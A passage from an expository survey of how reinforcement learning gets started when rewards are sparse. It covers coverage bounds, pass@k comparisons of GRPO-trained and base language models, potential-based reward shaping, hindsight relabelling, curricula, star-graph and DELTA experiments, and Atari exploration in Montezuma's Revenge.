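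Running time is another matter. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner in this framework must either get scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate at least a constant times

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

answers. With β = 0.036 and C = 1,000,000, this comes to about a million times the constant once there are 21,000 features or more. The proof hides a single good answer that the base model rarely gives. An adjusted version of the model is likely to give it only if its weights already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search through directions, which takes time exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model until the answer turns up.

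This bound applies only to learners that get their answers by sampling. Gaussian elimination finds the hidden set in the parity game by calculation, so coverage doesn't limit it. A language model can combine the two by sampling a program that does the elimination and then running it. The model may have almost no chance of guessing the hidden set but a good chance of writing the program, and then the bound depends on its coverage of the program.

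Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose running time grows in proportion to the coefficient:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and asks for scores only when the two answers in a pair differ in a way that earlier scored pairs don't cover. The number of such pairs depends on the number of features and not on how many answers it samples.
2. It estimates the weights from the scores, and adds further scored answers to improve the estimate.
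3. To produce an answer, it draws from the base model again and keeps a draw with a probability that rises with its estimated score. It ignores estimates based on too little data.

The running time matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors, but these can be large. For ten features, a coefficient of one million and β = 0.036, the formulas give about 77,000 scores and 5 × 10¹⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Scoring every sample until one succeeds would take about a million of each, so the guarantee here saves scores but allows far more samples than brute force. Even the finished policy may have to draw about a million samples from the base model per answer, so it works more like a filter on the base model than a model that can solve the problem by itself.

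Most practical training has no such filter and scores answers from the current version of the model. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm that sends only unfiltered answers from adjusted models to the verifier can keep both the number of answers it scores and its running time polynomial in all cases. This holds even if "polynomial" allows the running time to grow with e^(1/β). Like the proofs about linear value functions, their proof encodes logical formulas in the features.

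### Covering one step at a time

In the 20-step solution above, the base model covers the whole answer badly but each step well, since the largest ratio for a single step is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe a second algorithm whose running time depends on this step-by-step ratio instead of the ratio for whole answers. It works backwards from the last step, learning how to continue from partial answers it has stored. It also requires that the learner can return to a partial answer and continue from there, which is easy with text. The best policy must also have the same simple form at every step, a base probability adjusted by a weighted sum of features.

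The second condition is much harder to meet than it sounds. On the 20-step lock, random presses have a step-by-step ratio of at most 4, but the algorithm still can't make the all-or-nothing version easy, because each failed trial rules out only one sequence. The lock fails the condition because a few features can't capture the value of a press, which depends on every press before it. After one wrong press, no later press is better than any other. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, a useful lemma may have recognisable features that make it useful in many places. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and regard the extension to general neural networks as perhaps the most important open question.

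### What repeated sampling can measure

Nobody can calculate a real model's coverage coefficient on an unsolved problem, because that requires knowing the best policy. But researchers can estimate success rates by sampling. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability s has a 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts. For k = 256, this is 92% if s is one in a hundred, 23% if it is one in a thousand, and 0.03% if it is one in a million. Pass@256 can therefore identify problems that a model solves fairly often, but it cannot distinguish problems the model rarely solves from those it never solves.

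Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or just makes them use existing ones more reliably. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained by GRPO, on six benchmarks ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to the 30 American competition problems of AIME 2024. They also tested models for programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

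For a closer look, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems and tested it on 821 others, as well as on MATH500:

| Qwen2.5-7B | 821 new problems, pass@1 | 821 new problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
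| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on one attempt, but the number it solved within 256 attempts had fallen by about 43. However, three of the six training algorithms compared produced models that solved more of the new problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, though at most five more. All six also did slightly better than the base model on MATH500, where they could not have beaten it by much.

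On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

This is roughly what we would expect from GRPO, which learns nothing from groups of attempts without a success and so rarely reinforces a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts. Training also makes the model's answers less varied, and some rare successes disappear. Yue and colleagues found that lower variety was only part of the explanation. When they raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, by contrast, trains a model to imitate the written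 reasoning of a stronger one, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model at every k.

Their strongest conclusion is that all the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the base models. To support this, they also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them quite typical of the base model's own answers. But this check used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Taken literally, the conclusion is also nearly trivial. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every finite string some positive probability, so every correct solution already "exists" in every base model. To be useful, the claim has to state how many attempts the base model gets.

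### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues therefore compared models question by question at a fixed number of attempts. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the base model did. They used up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Losses exceeded gains in every overall comparison. The clearest case is the second version of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that researchers mostly at NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time. Across 3,404 questions, it gained 48 and lost 175.

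Two equally good models would also differ on some questions by luck, but each should then win about as often as the other. A split of 175 lost to 48 gained is far too uneven for luck. For a larger model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the split was 23 to 16, which could easily be chance. ProRL's base model had already solved 2,563 questions, which left only 841 to gain. The trained model lost 6.8% of the first group and gained 5.7% of the second. A model can therefore lose more questions than it gains and still solve a fair share of those its base model had not solved.

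The largest improvements were in reliability. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% on a single attempt and its base model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. For someone who can make only one attempt, or who has no verifier to pick out the right answer from a thousand, reliability matters more than the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Someone trying to solve an open problem with a reliable checker needs only one success and would do better with the base model.

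In another comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics data in two ways. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of Minerva problems on one attempt, against 36.0% for the model trained to imitate worked solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the imitation-trained model solved 66.9%, the base model without either training 63.2%, and the reinforcement-trained model 55.2%. So the base model could be trained to solve more of the problems within 256 attempts, but this took worked solutions rather than a score alone.

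### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that guesses a lot could therefore appear to have wide coverage without being able to solve the problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k. An attempt counts only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem three times in 1,024 attempts, each time through faulty reasoning, its pass@1,024 on that problem is 1 but its CoT-pass@1,024 is 0.

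Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the training data.

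A smaller language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. Even occasional mistakes matter when k is large. If 50 attempts reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Wrongly accepted solutions would mostly help the base model, so they can't explain its deficit. A judge that rejected sound but untidy solutions could exaggerate the deficit, since base models tend to write less tidily.

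Guessing also can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning by hand for the hardest GSM8K questions each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, but those are too few problems to settle much. The curves crossed in the same way for programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

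Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why scoring only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%, and that 20% of the model's attempts are sound. The average score is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.5 and faulty ones about −0.4, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The argument works whenever sound reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to give the right answer. But it assumes that each group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems on which every attempt fails, and it doesn't explain where the first sound attempt comes from.

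Their own training run also shows how slowly this can happen. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. Because nearly all the scores were equal, GRPO could do little to correct the flaws.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early or stayed within mathematics, where base models have already seen a great deal. ProRL tested this idea. Wu and colleagues describe it as combining GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replacing the model from which the penalty measures distance, so that the policy can keep changing without drifting too far at once. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers reported solutions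 that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled at first.

The later question-by-question count partly supports ProRL. Of the 48 questions ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and an earlier version of the model kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?* share four authors, so the finding that the recipe lost more questions than it gained came partly from ProRL's own team. ProRL can expand what a model solves on some tasks and still reduce the total across many tasks.

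Training for longer does not always help. When Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model gained coverage partway through training and then lost it. These runs may differ from ProRL because of the recipe, the tasks or both, and we can't tell which by comparing finished models.

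Tu and colleagues warn that published comparisons sometimes give the trained model more attempts than the base model, and that some benchmarks probably leaked into the training data. Their standardised runs differed from the published AIME 2024 results by 7.87 points for one small model and 6.14 for another. These differences are larger than many of the effects in dispute. They would not reverse a gap such as 96% to 12%, but they make a lead of one or two points at large k hard to interpret.

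### Help at the edge of the model's ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. The researchers first sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs. They then pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256, choosing the easiest in each group. A teacher provides worked solutions, and the model learns to imitate them. It then trains with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The researchers repeat the procedure with the improved model, for three rounds in all.

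Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 also improved for all five models, so the wider coverage did not make them less reliable. Two of the three benchmarks contain only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem adds over three points to the score, but a consistent gain across several model families is less likely to be due to chance.

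The result counts against the idea that the base model sets a permanent limit on any training that includes reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that a score alone can take a model past that limit, because the worked solutions contain information that no score provided, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens coverage. The teacher lowers the coverage coefficient by changing the starting point. If a few examples raise the success rate on a kind of problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the coefficient falls from a million to at most a hundred, and a group of 64 attempts will then contain a success about half the time. No teacher can supply a worked solution to a problem that nobody has solved, though one might supply solutions to similar problems.

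## How learning gets started when every attempt fails

A worked solution from a teacher can help a model that fails every attempt at a problem. A designer can also give credit for partial progress, set easier versions of the task, or count a failed attempt as a success at something else. All of these add information that a score of zero doesn't contain, so somebody has to have that information or generate it.

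### Reward shaping

In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet when it hears the word "slippers", then for going near the slippers, and later for picking them up. A trainer who rewarded only the complete fetch might never give a reward. Reward shaping applies the same idea to learning algorithms by adding rewards for progress to the original reward.

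Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal.

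*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A bicycle can stand at four places in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Every move between places costs 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each move forward between places. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. Riding straight from the first place to the goal earns 106 points, but only once. If trials have no time limit, the bicycle can beat any total earned by riding straight to the goal if it goes back and forth for long enough.

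Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. A round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

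This works because, over a whole trial, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. If every trial ends in a state with potential zero, all trials from the same starting state get the same total bonus, −Φ(start), whatever the policy does in between. The best achievable value of taking action a in state s, Q*(s, a), becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays the best. The values of any other policy shift by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some tasks.

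The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds it. In the SHA-256 game, the number of matching bits would be a valid potential, but it wouldn't help the learner. The most helpful potential is the optimal value, V*. With it, the best move in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse move has a negative average, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. But a designer would have to solve the task to know V*.

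With the bonus added, the reward for a move is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which has the same form as the credit δ that a critic computes from its predictions. The designer is in effect guessing the critic's predictions before training starts. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that starts with the potential as its initial value estimates makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonuses.

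In practice the guesses are rough. Ng and colleagues tried one on a grid where 80% of moves go in the intended direction. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In a version where the player had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags collected so far. For a humanoid robot learning to run, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed. It also points out that most successes in robotics have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee, so their designers had to watch for unintended behavior, such as the bicycle riding in circles, themselves.

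### Failed attempts as successes at another goal

A hockey player who shoots wide to the right has found a shot that would score if the net were further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning method on this observation. The policy takes the state and a goal as input. After a trial that misses its goal, the learner stores the trial twice, once as a failure at the original goal and once as a success at the goal it reached. The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not how the environment responds to them.

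The method needs a rule that finds, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. It also needs a learning algorithm that can use trials collected by a different policy, since a player aiming for the second goal might have acted differently.

The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an untrained network almost never gets any reward but −1. DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the value of each action, solved the task only up to 13 bits. It solved 50 bits when failed trials were also relabelled, so that a row the network had actually reached counted as the target. The trained network could reach targets that weren't in its training because the same skill, flipping the bits that differ from the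 target, works for every target.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects with a reward that registered only success or failure. Relabelling made the training possible, and it worked better with this reward than with shaped rewards. For lifting, they at first had to start half of the trials with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table rather than in the air, which mixed in an easier version of the task.

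Relabelling still depends on the learner getting near the goals that matter by chance. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that this becomes exponentially less likely as the goals get further from the starting state.

Relabelled successes do not always teach anything useful. Every failed sequence on the 20-step lock would open a lock with that sequence as its combination. A learner could collect a million such successes, but they would only teach it to press the combination it is given, and it is not given the real lock's combination. In the SHA-256 game the learner can see the target, and every guess is a correct answer for the output it produces, so the learner can generate solved examples without limit. If the hash function is secure, no feasible learner can generalise from them, because an attacker could generate the same examples and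 train the same learner. The row of bits has a simple relation between a goal and the actions that reach it, which the hash function lacks.

### Showing part of a solution

A demonstration is the most direct remedy, but the learner doesn't always need to see all of it. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) follows 147 mathematics problems that a model failed to solve in 64 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO training left the great majority of them without a learning signal throughout. In the proposed method, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a solution in separate steps. The student model sees a fraction of these steps as a hint and has to write a complete solution. The fraction starts high enough for the student to succeed reliably, then falls towards zero.

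This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A model that picks the right step half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If it sees the first 17 steps, it succeeds once in eight. When it can complete the last three steps reliably, the trainer hides three more, and the success rate is again about one in eight. Seven such stages cover the whole solution, and getting a first success at every stage takes about 52 attempts in total. Making each stage reliable takes more attempts, but the attempts needed for each stage add up instead of multiplying, as on the lock that counts correct presses.

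Smaller hints can fail to get learning started. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) measures how much it helps to replace one step of a student's reasoning with a teacher's step. The benefit is greatest on problems of middling difficulty and low on problems where every attempt fails, probably because those attempts contain several mistakes and correcting one is not enough.

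A student model can still make progress on problems it always fails by training on other problems. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), a teacher model corrected single steps of the student's attempts. The researchers set aside the problems that the student failed even after several corrections, then trained it to imitate the corrected attempts at other problems. On 200 of the problems set aside, the student's success rate rose from zero to 17.3% in mathematics and 20.4% in search tasks. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 24.3% and 26.3%.

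Sometimes a trainer knows the right answer but has no worked solution to show the model. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to sort reports of security flaws and attacks into standard categories, including one list of 944. When none of a model's eight attempts was fully correct, the researchers gave it the right answer and asked for a short justification. They discarded justifications that were wrong or poor, or that revealed the model had been given the answer, and trained the model to produce the rest from the original question alone. Across four models and 12 benchmarks, this raised the average score by 4.3 percentage points over plain GRPO.

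All of this requires someone who can solve the problem or at least knows the answer. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes that a teacher that never solves a problem provides no correct demonstration to imitate, however many attempts it makes. The students in that work became more reliable than their teacher on one set of logic problems, but they did so by learning strategies that the teacher sometimes found.

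### The star-graph experiment

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ruled out demonstrations to see what else could start learning. Their task uses a star graph, a central point with several branches that never meet. The model reads a list of which points are connected and must write the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. The reward is 1 for the right path and 0 for any other. In the hard version, the graph has 10 branches of length 10.

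The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never solved the hard version. A model that could follow one branch without mistakes and picked the branch at random would succeed one time in ten, so this model must have been failing even at following branches. The researchers trained it with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
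- VinePPO, which returns to points in the middle of an answer and generates several continuations from each, to see whether the last step made success more likely.
- Rewarding Progress, which does the same but lets a different model, the prover, write the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which aims for at least one success among N attempts and so encourages varied answers.

All four methods stayed at zero, even though VinePPO and Rewarding Progress trained for about five times as long as the others. The methods themselves worked, since all four learned a version of the task with three branches of length 3, where the model started at about 20%.

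VinePPO can credit a step only if some continuation started before or after that step succeeds. When every continuation fails, every step gets zero credit, so the nominally dense reward is as sparse as the original. Prakash and Buvanesh tried to fix Rewarding Progress with better provers, which solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. About half of the steps or more then received some credit, but the model still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model. Best-of-N training pushed so strongly against failed answers that the model's text broke down in a similar way. The researchers had to write their own versions of several of these methods because no code was published, so the failures are somewhat weaker evidence than the successes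 on small graphs suggest.

Changing the training data worked. When half of the training graphs were smaller, with five branches of length 5, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs too. Even a model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. At that success rate, only about one in 200 of the study's five-answer groups would contain no correct answer.

Two other mixtures failed. When the easy graphs had two branches of length 5, the average training reward stopped at around 0.5, meaning that the model had learned only the easy half. It often explored only two branches before answering, but that can't fully explain the failure, since two branches out of ten would include the right one a fifth of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. The model probably also made mistakes on branches twice as long as those it had practised. When the easy graphs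 had five branches of length 2, the model looked up the answer directly in the list of connections, and on the hard graphs it never went back from a wrong branch to try another. In both cases the easy task had a shortcut that didn't work on the hard one. Neither shortcut solves graphs with five branches of length 5, so the model had to learn to follow a branch to its end, return, and try the next.

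This would be hard to predict for an unfamiliar task, so Prakash and Buvanesh suggest mixing in every easier version available. When they trained the model on all three easy kinds of graph and the hard kind, it learned all four. The trainer doesn't have to choose among the easier versions, but the method works only if one of them is a useful intermediate task. The study also tested only one small model on an artificial problem.

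### DELTA

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to teach a model to solve a type of problem at which it had always failed. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and new families of puzzles, so that the model could not have seen either before. In the HAS family, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

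Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If those attempts covered all 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Training with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, made no progress.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that a factory that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct. Averaging over tests can also favour the wrong model. A model that passes 90% of the tests on every puzzle but solves none scores higher than one that solves half the puzzles and passes half the tests on the rest.

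But the stalled model was a better starting point. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give a complete solution about once every 13 steps. Sun and colleagues switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after long training without apparent progress. They describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy.

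A jump like this can happen without a sudden discovery, because learning from successes speeds up as successes become more common. Suppose one adjustable number controls how often the model uses the right method. Under the plain policy gradient, the success rate p then grows at a speed proportional to p²(1 − p)², so going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about as long as going from 0.2% to 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The curve is therefore consistent with the model finding the strategy early in the plateau and using it more and more often.

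Replaying earlier successful answers during training and showing the model which tests it had failed each made the jump happen sooner. But replay slowed later improvement, and the feedback made training less stable.

The researchers also tried a curriculum in place of the partial credit. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised on a family called REGEX, where programs recognise repeating patterns of colours, and another on COMPR, where programs read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The two families are about equally difficult for models, but only the copy trained on REGEX went on to master HAS, presumably because REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family, PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little and stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle completely.

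To test how far such skills carry over, Sun and colleagues used a separate set of tasks, in which the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating shapes. The base model could already solve some of these. After training on the basic level, it passed all tests on 70–85% of basic problems and 50–75% of slightly harder ones, but on fewer than 10% of hard ones. It solved 60–70% of problems that joined two conditions it had practised only separately, but stayed near zero on qualitatively different problems, such as those with special starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly. This test did not include the *Manufactoria* puzzles, so it doesn't measure how well a skill learned from zero transfers.

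### How stages fit the coverage bound

Sun and colleagues present DELTA as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. DELTA refutes a strong form of that view, but it is consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues, under which a badly covered answer takes an enormous number of samples to find. That bound applies to a single starting model and a single reward. Partial credit changes which answers count as good, and training on easier tasks first changes the model that starts the hard task. Each stage then has its own coverage coefficient, and all of them can be small even if the coefficient for going directly from the first model to the final task is extremely large.

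A stage is useful only if the model already succeeds at it now and then and learning it raises the success rate on the next stage. Sampling some answers is enough to test the first condition, but the second usually becomes clear only after training. Graphs with two branches and the COMPR puzzles met the first condition but failed the second.

The information in these stages came from different sources. Partial credit on *Manufactoria* took almost no extra work, because the tests already existed and running them doesn't require a solution. That makes it better than counting correct presses on a lock, which requires knowing the combination. The smaller graphs came from a generator with two adjustable numbers, and the researchers could tell in advance that solving them was a similar task.

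### Who makes the stages

For an unsolved problem, the intermediate stages may be unknown. In two-player games, self-play provides them automatically, because a copy of the learner is always an opponent of about the right strength. Several projects from 2026 try something similar for mathematics and programming by having a language model write the practice problems.

Some methods only adjust the difficulty of the practice problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a teacher writes a programming puzzle, sees how often a student solves it, and revises it over several rounds. The same model plays both roles but gets more time to reason as the teacher. *TTSR* (2026) has a teacher study a student's failed reasoning and write variants that target its weaknesses. The teacher's reward includes a term that is highest when the student solves a variant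 half the time. *Question Begets Question* (2026) takes the problems a model mostly gets right and asks a teacher for new variants, so the practice builds on what the model can already do.

Practice problems that a model solves half the time are good for GRPO, but they may not lead to the target. A filter for that success rate could pass graphs with two branches as easily as graphs with five. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SOAR, in which one copy of a model writes practice problems and a second copy trains on them. The first copy is rewarded for how much the second improves on a set of real, hard problems, drawn from those the model failed in all of 128 attempts, and gets no reward for suitable difficulty alone.

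This is the right thing to reward, but the writer of the practice problems can now fail on every attempt, just as the solver did on the hard set. If no set of practice problems leads to even one success there, the writer's reward is always zero and it has nothing to learn from. The method depends on the model writing some useful practice problems by chance before it can solve the hard ones. That is plausible for a model that has read a lot of textbooks, since writing a relevant exercise can be much easier than solving an olympiad problem.

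Practice problems also need correct answers. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses several teacher models to split a hard problem into easier ones with worked solutions. Student models that failed the hard problem then try it again after reading the easier ones and their solutions. If this doesn't raise any student's accuracy, the teacher tries a different split. But the procedure discards any problem that none of the teachers can solve. *TTSR* and *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) don't need a stronger solver because they treat the student's own most common answer as correct. If the student usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces it.

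An open problem with a reliable checker avoids some of this trouble, since the checker can score attempts at the problem itself even when nobody knows the answer. But if that is the only target problem, the student's improvement on it stays at zero until the student solves it. A method like SOAR would have to measure progress on related problems that are already within reach, and somebody would have to guess which of those problems the student should get better at to solve the open one.

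## Video games and board games

Many games have built-in intermediate stages, which somebody has to invent for an unsolved problem. Space Invaders, for example, awards points for each alien shot, so a player starts scoring long before clearing the screen. The program that runs a game also computes the score exactly and can start a new trial as soon as the last one ends. Games are therefore the most favorable case for the claim that anything that can be scored can be learned, yet for years programs failed to learn a few of them.

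### Forty-nine Atari games

DQN, DeepMind's method of training a network to estimate the value of each action, became widely known in 2015 for playing games from the Atari 2600, a late-1970s console. It received the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score, but no rules. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that one network design with one set of settings beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. It scored above 75% on more than half of the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks.

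After each move, training pushes the network's estimate for that move towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action on the next screen)

where r is the reward just earned and γ is slightly below 1. A move that leads to a promising screen becomes promising itself, so the credit for a point gradually spreads back to the moves that prepared it. The system also stores past moves and trains on random samples of them. When DeepMind's researchers switched this off, performance fell severely.

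The researchers' only change to the score was to count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, because some games award points in ones and others in thousands. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost worth 200 points therefore counted the same as a dot worth 10. Training took 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play at normal speed, whereas the human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

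DQN's average score on Montezuma's Revenge was zero, and the tester's was 4,367. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid, and the first points come from picking up a key that is visible from the start. The explorer begins on a ledge near the top of the room. To get the key, the player has to:

1. climb down a ladder to a platform in the middle of the room;
2. jump to the right and catch a hanging rope;
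3. jump from the rope to another platform;
4. climb down a second ladder to the floor;
5. run left and jump over a rolling skull;
6. climb a third ladder and jump to the key.

The key pays 100 points, and nothing before it pays anything. Touching the skull or falling too far costs a life.

DQN explores by choosing some of its actions at random, nearly all of them at first and about one in ten later on. As long as every trial has scored zero, its value estimates contain no useful information, so the rest of its play is aimless too. Random moves also tend to undo one another. On a ladder, the agent goes up and down without getting anywhere, and a badly timed jump ends in a fatal fall.

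Suppose random play had a 1 in 20 chance of completing each of the six steps before losing a life. It would then reach the key about once every 20⁶, or 64 million, lives. At ten seconds per life, that is about 20 years of continuous play, while DQN had 38 days. If each new life instead began at the furthest step reached so far, about 120 lives would be enough.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

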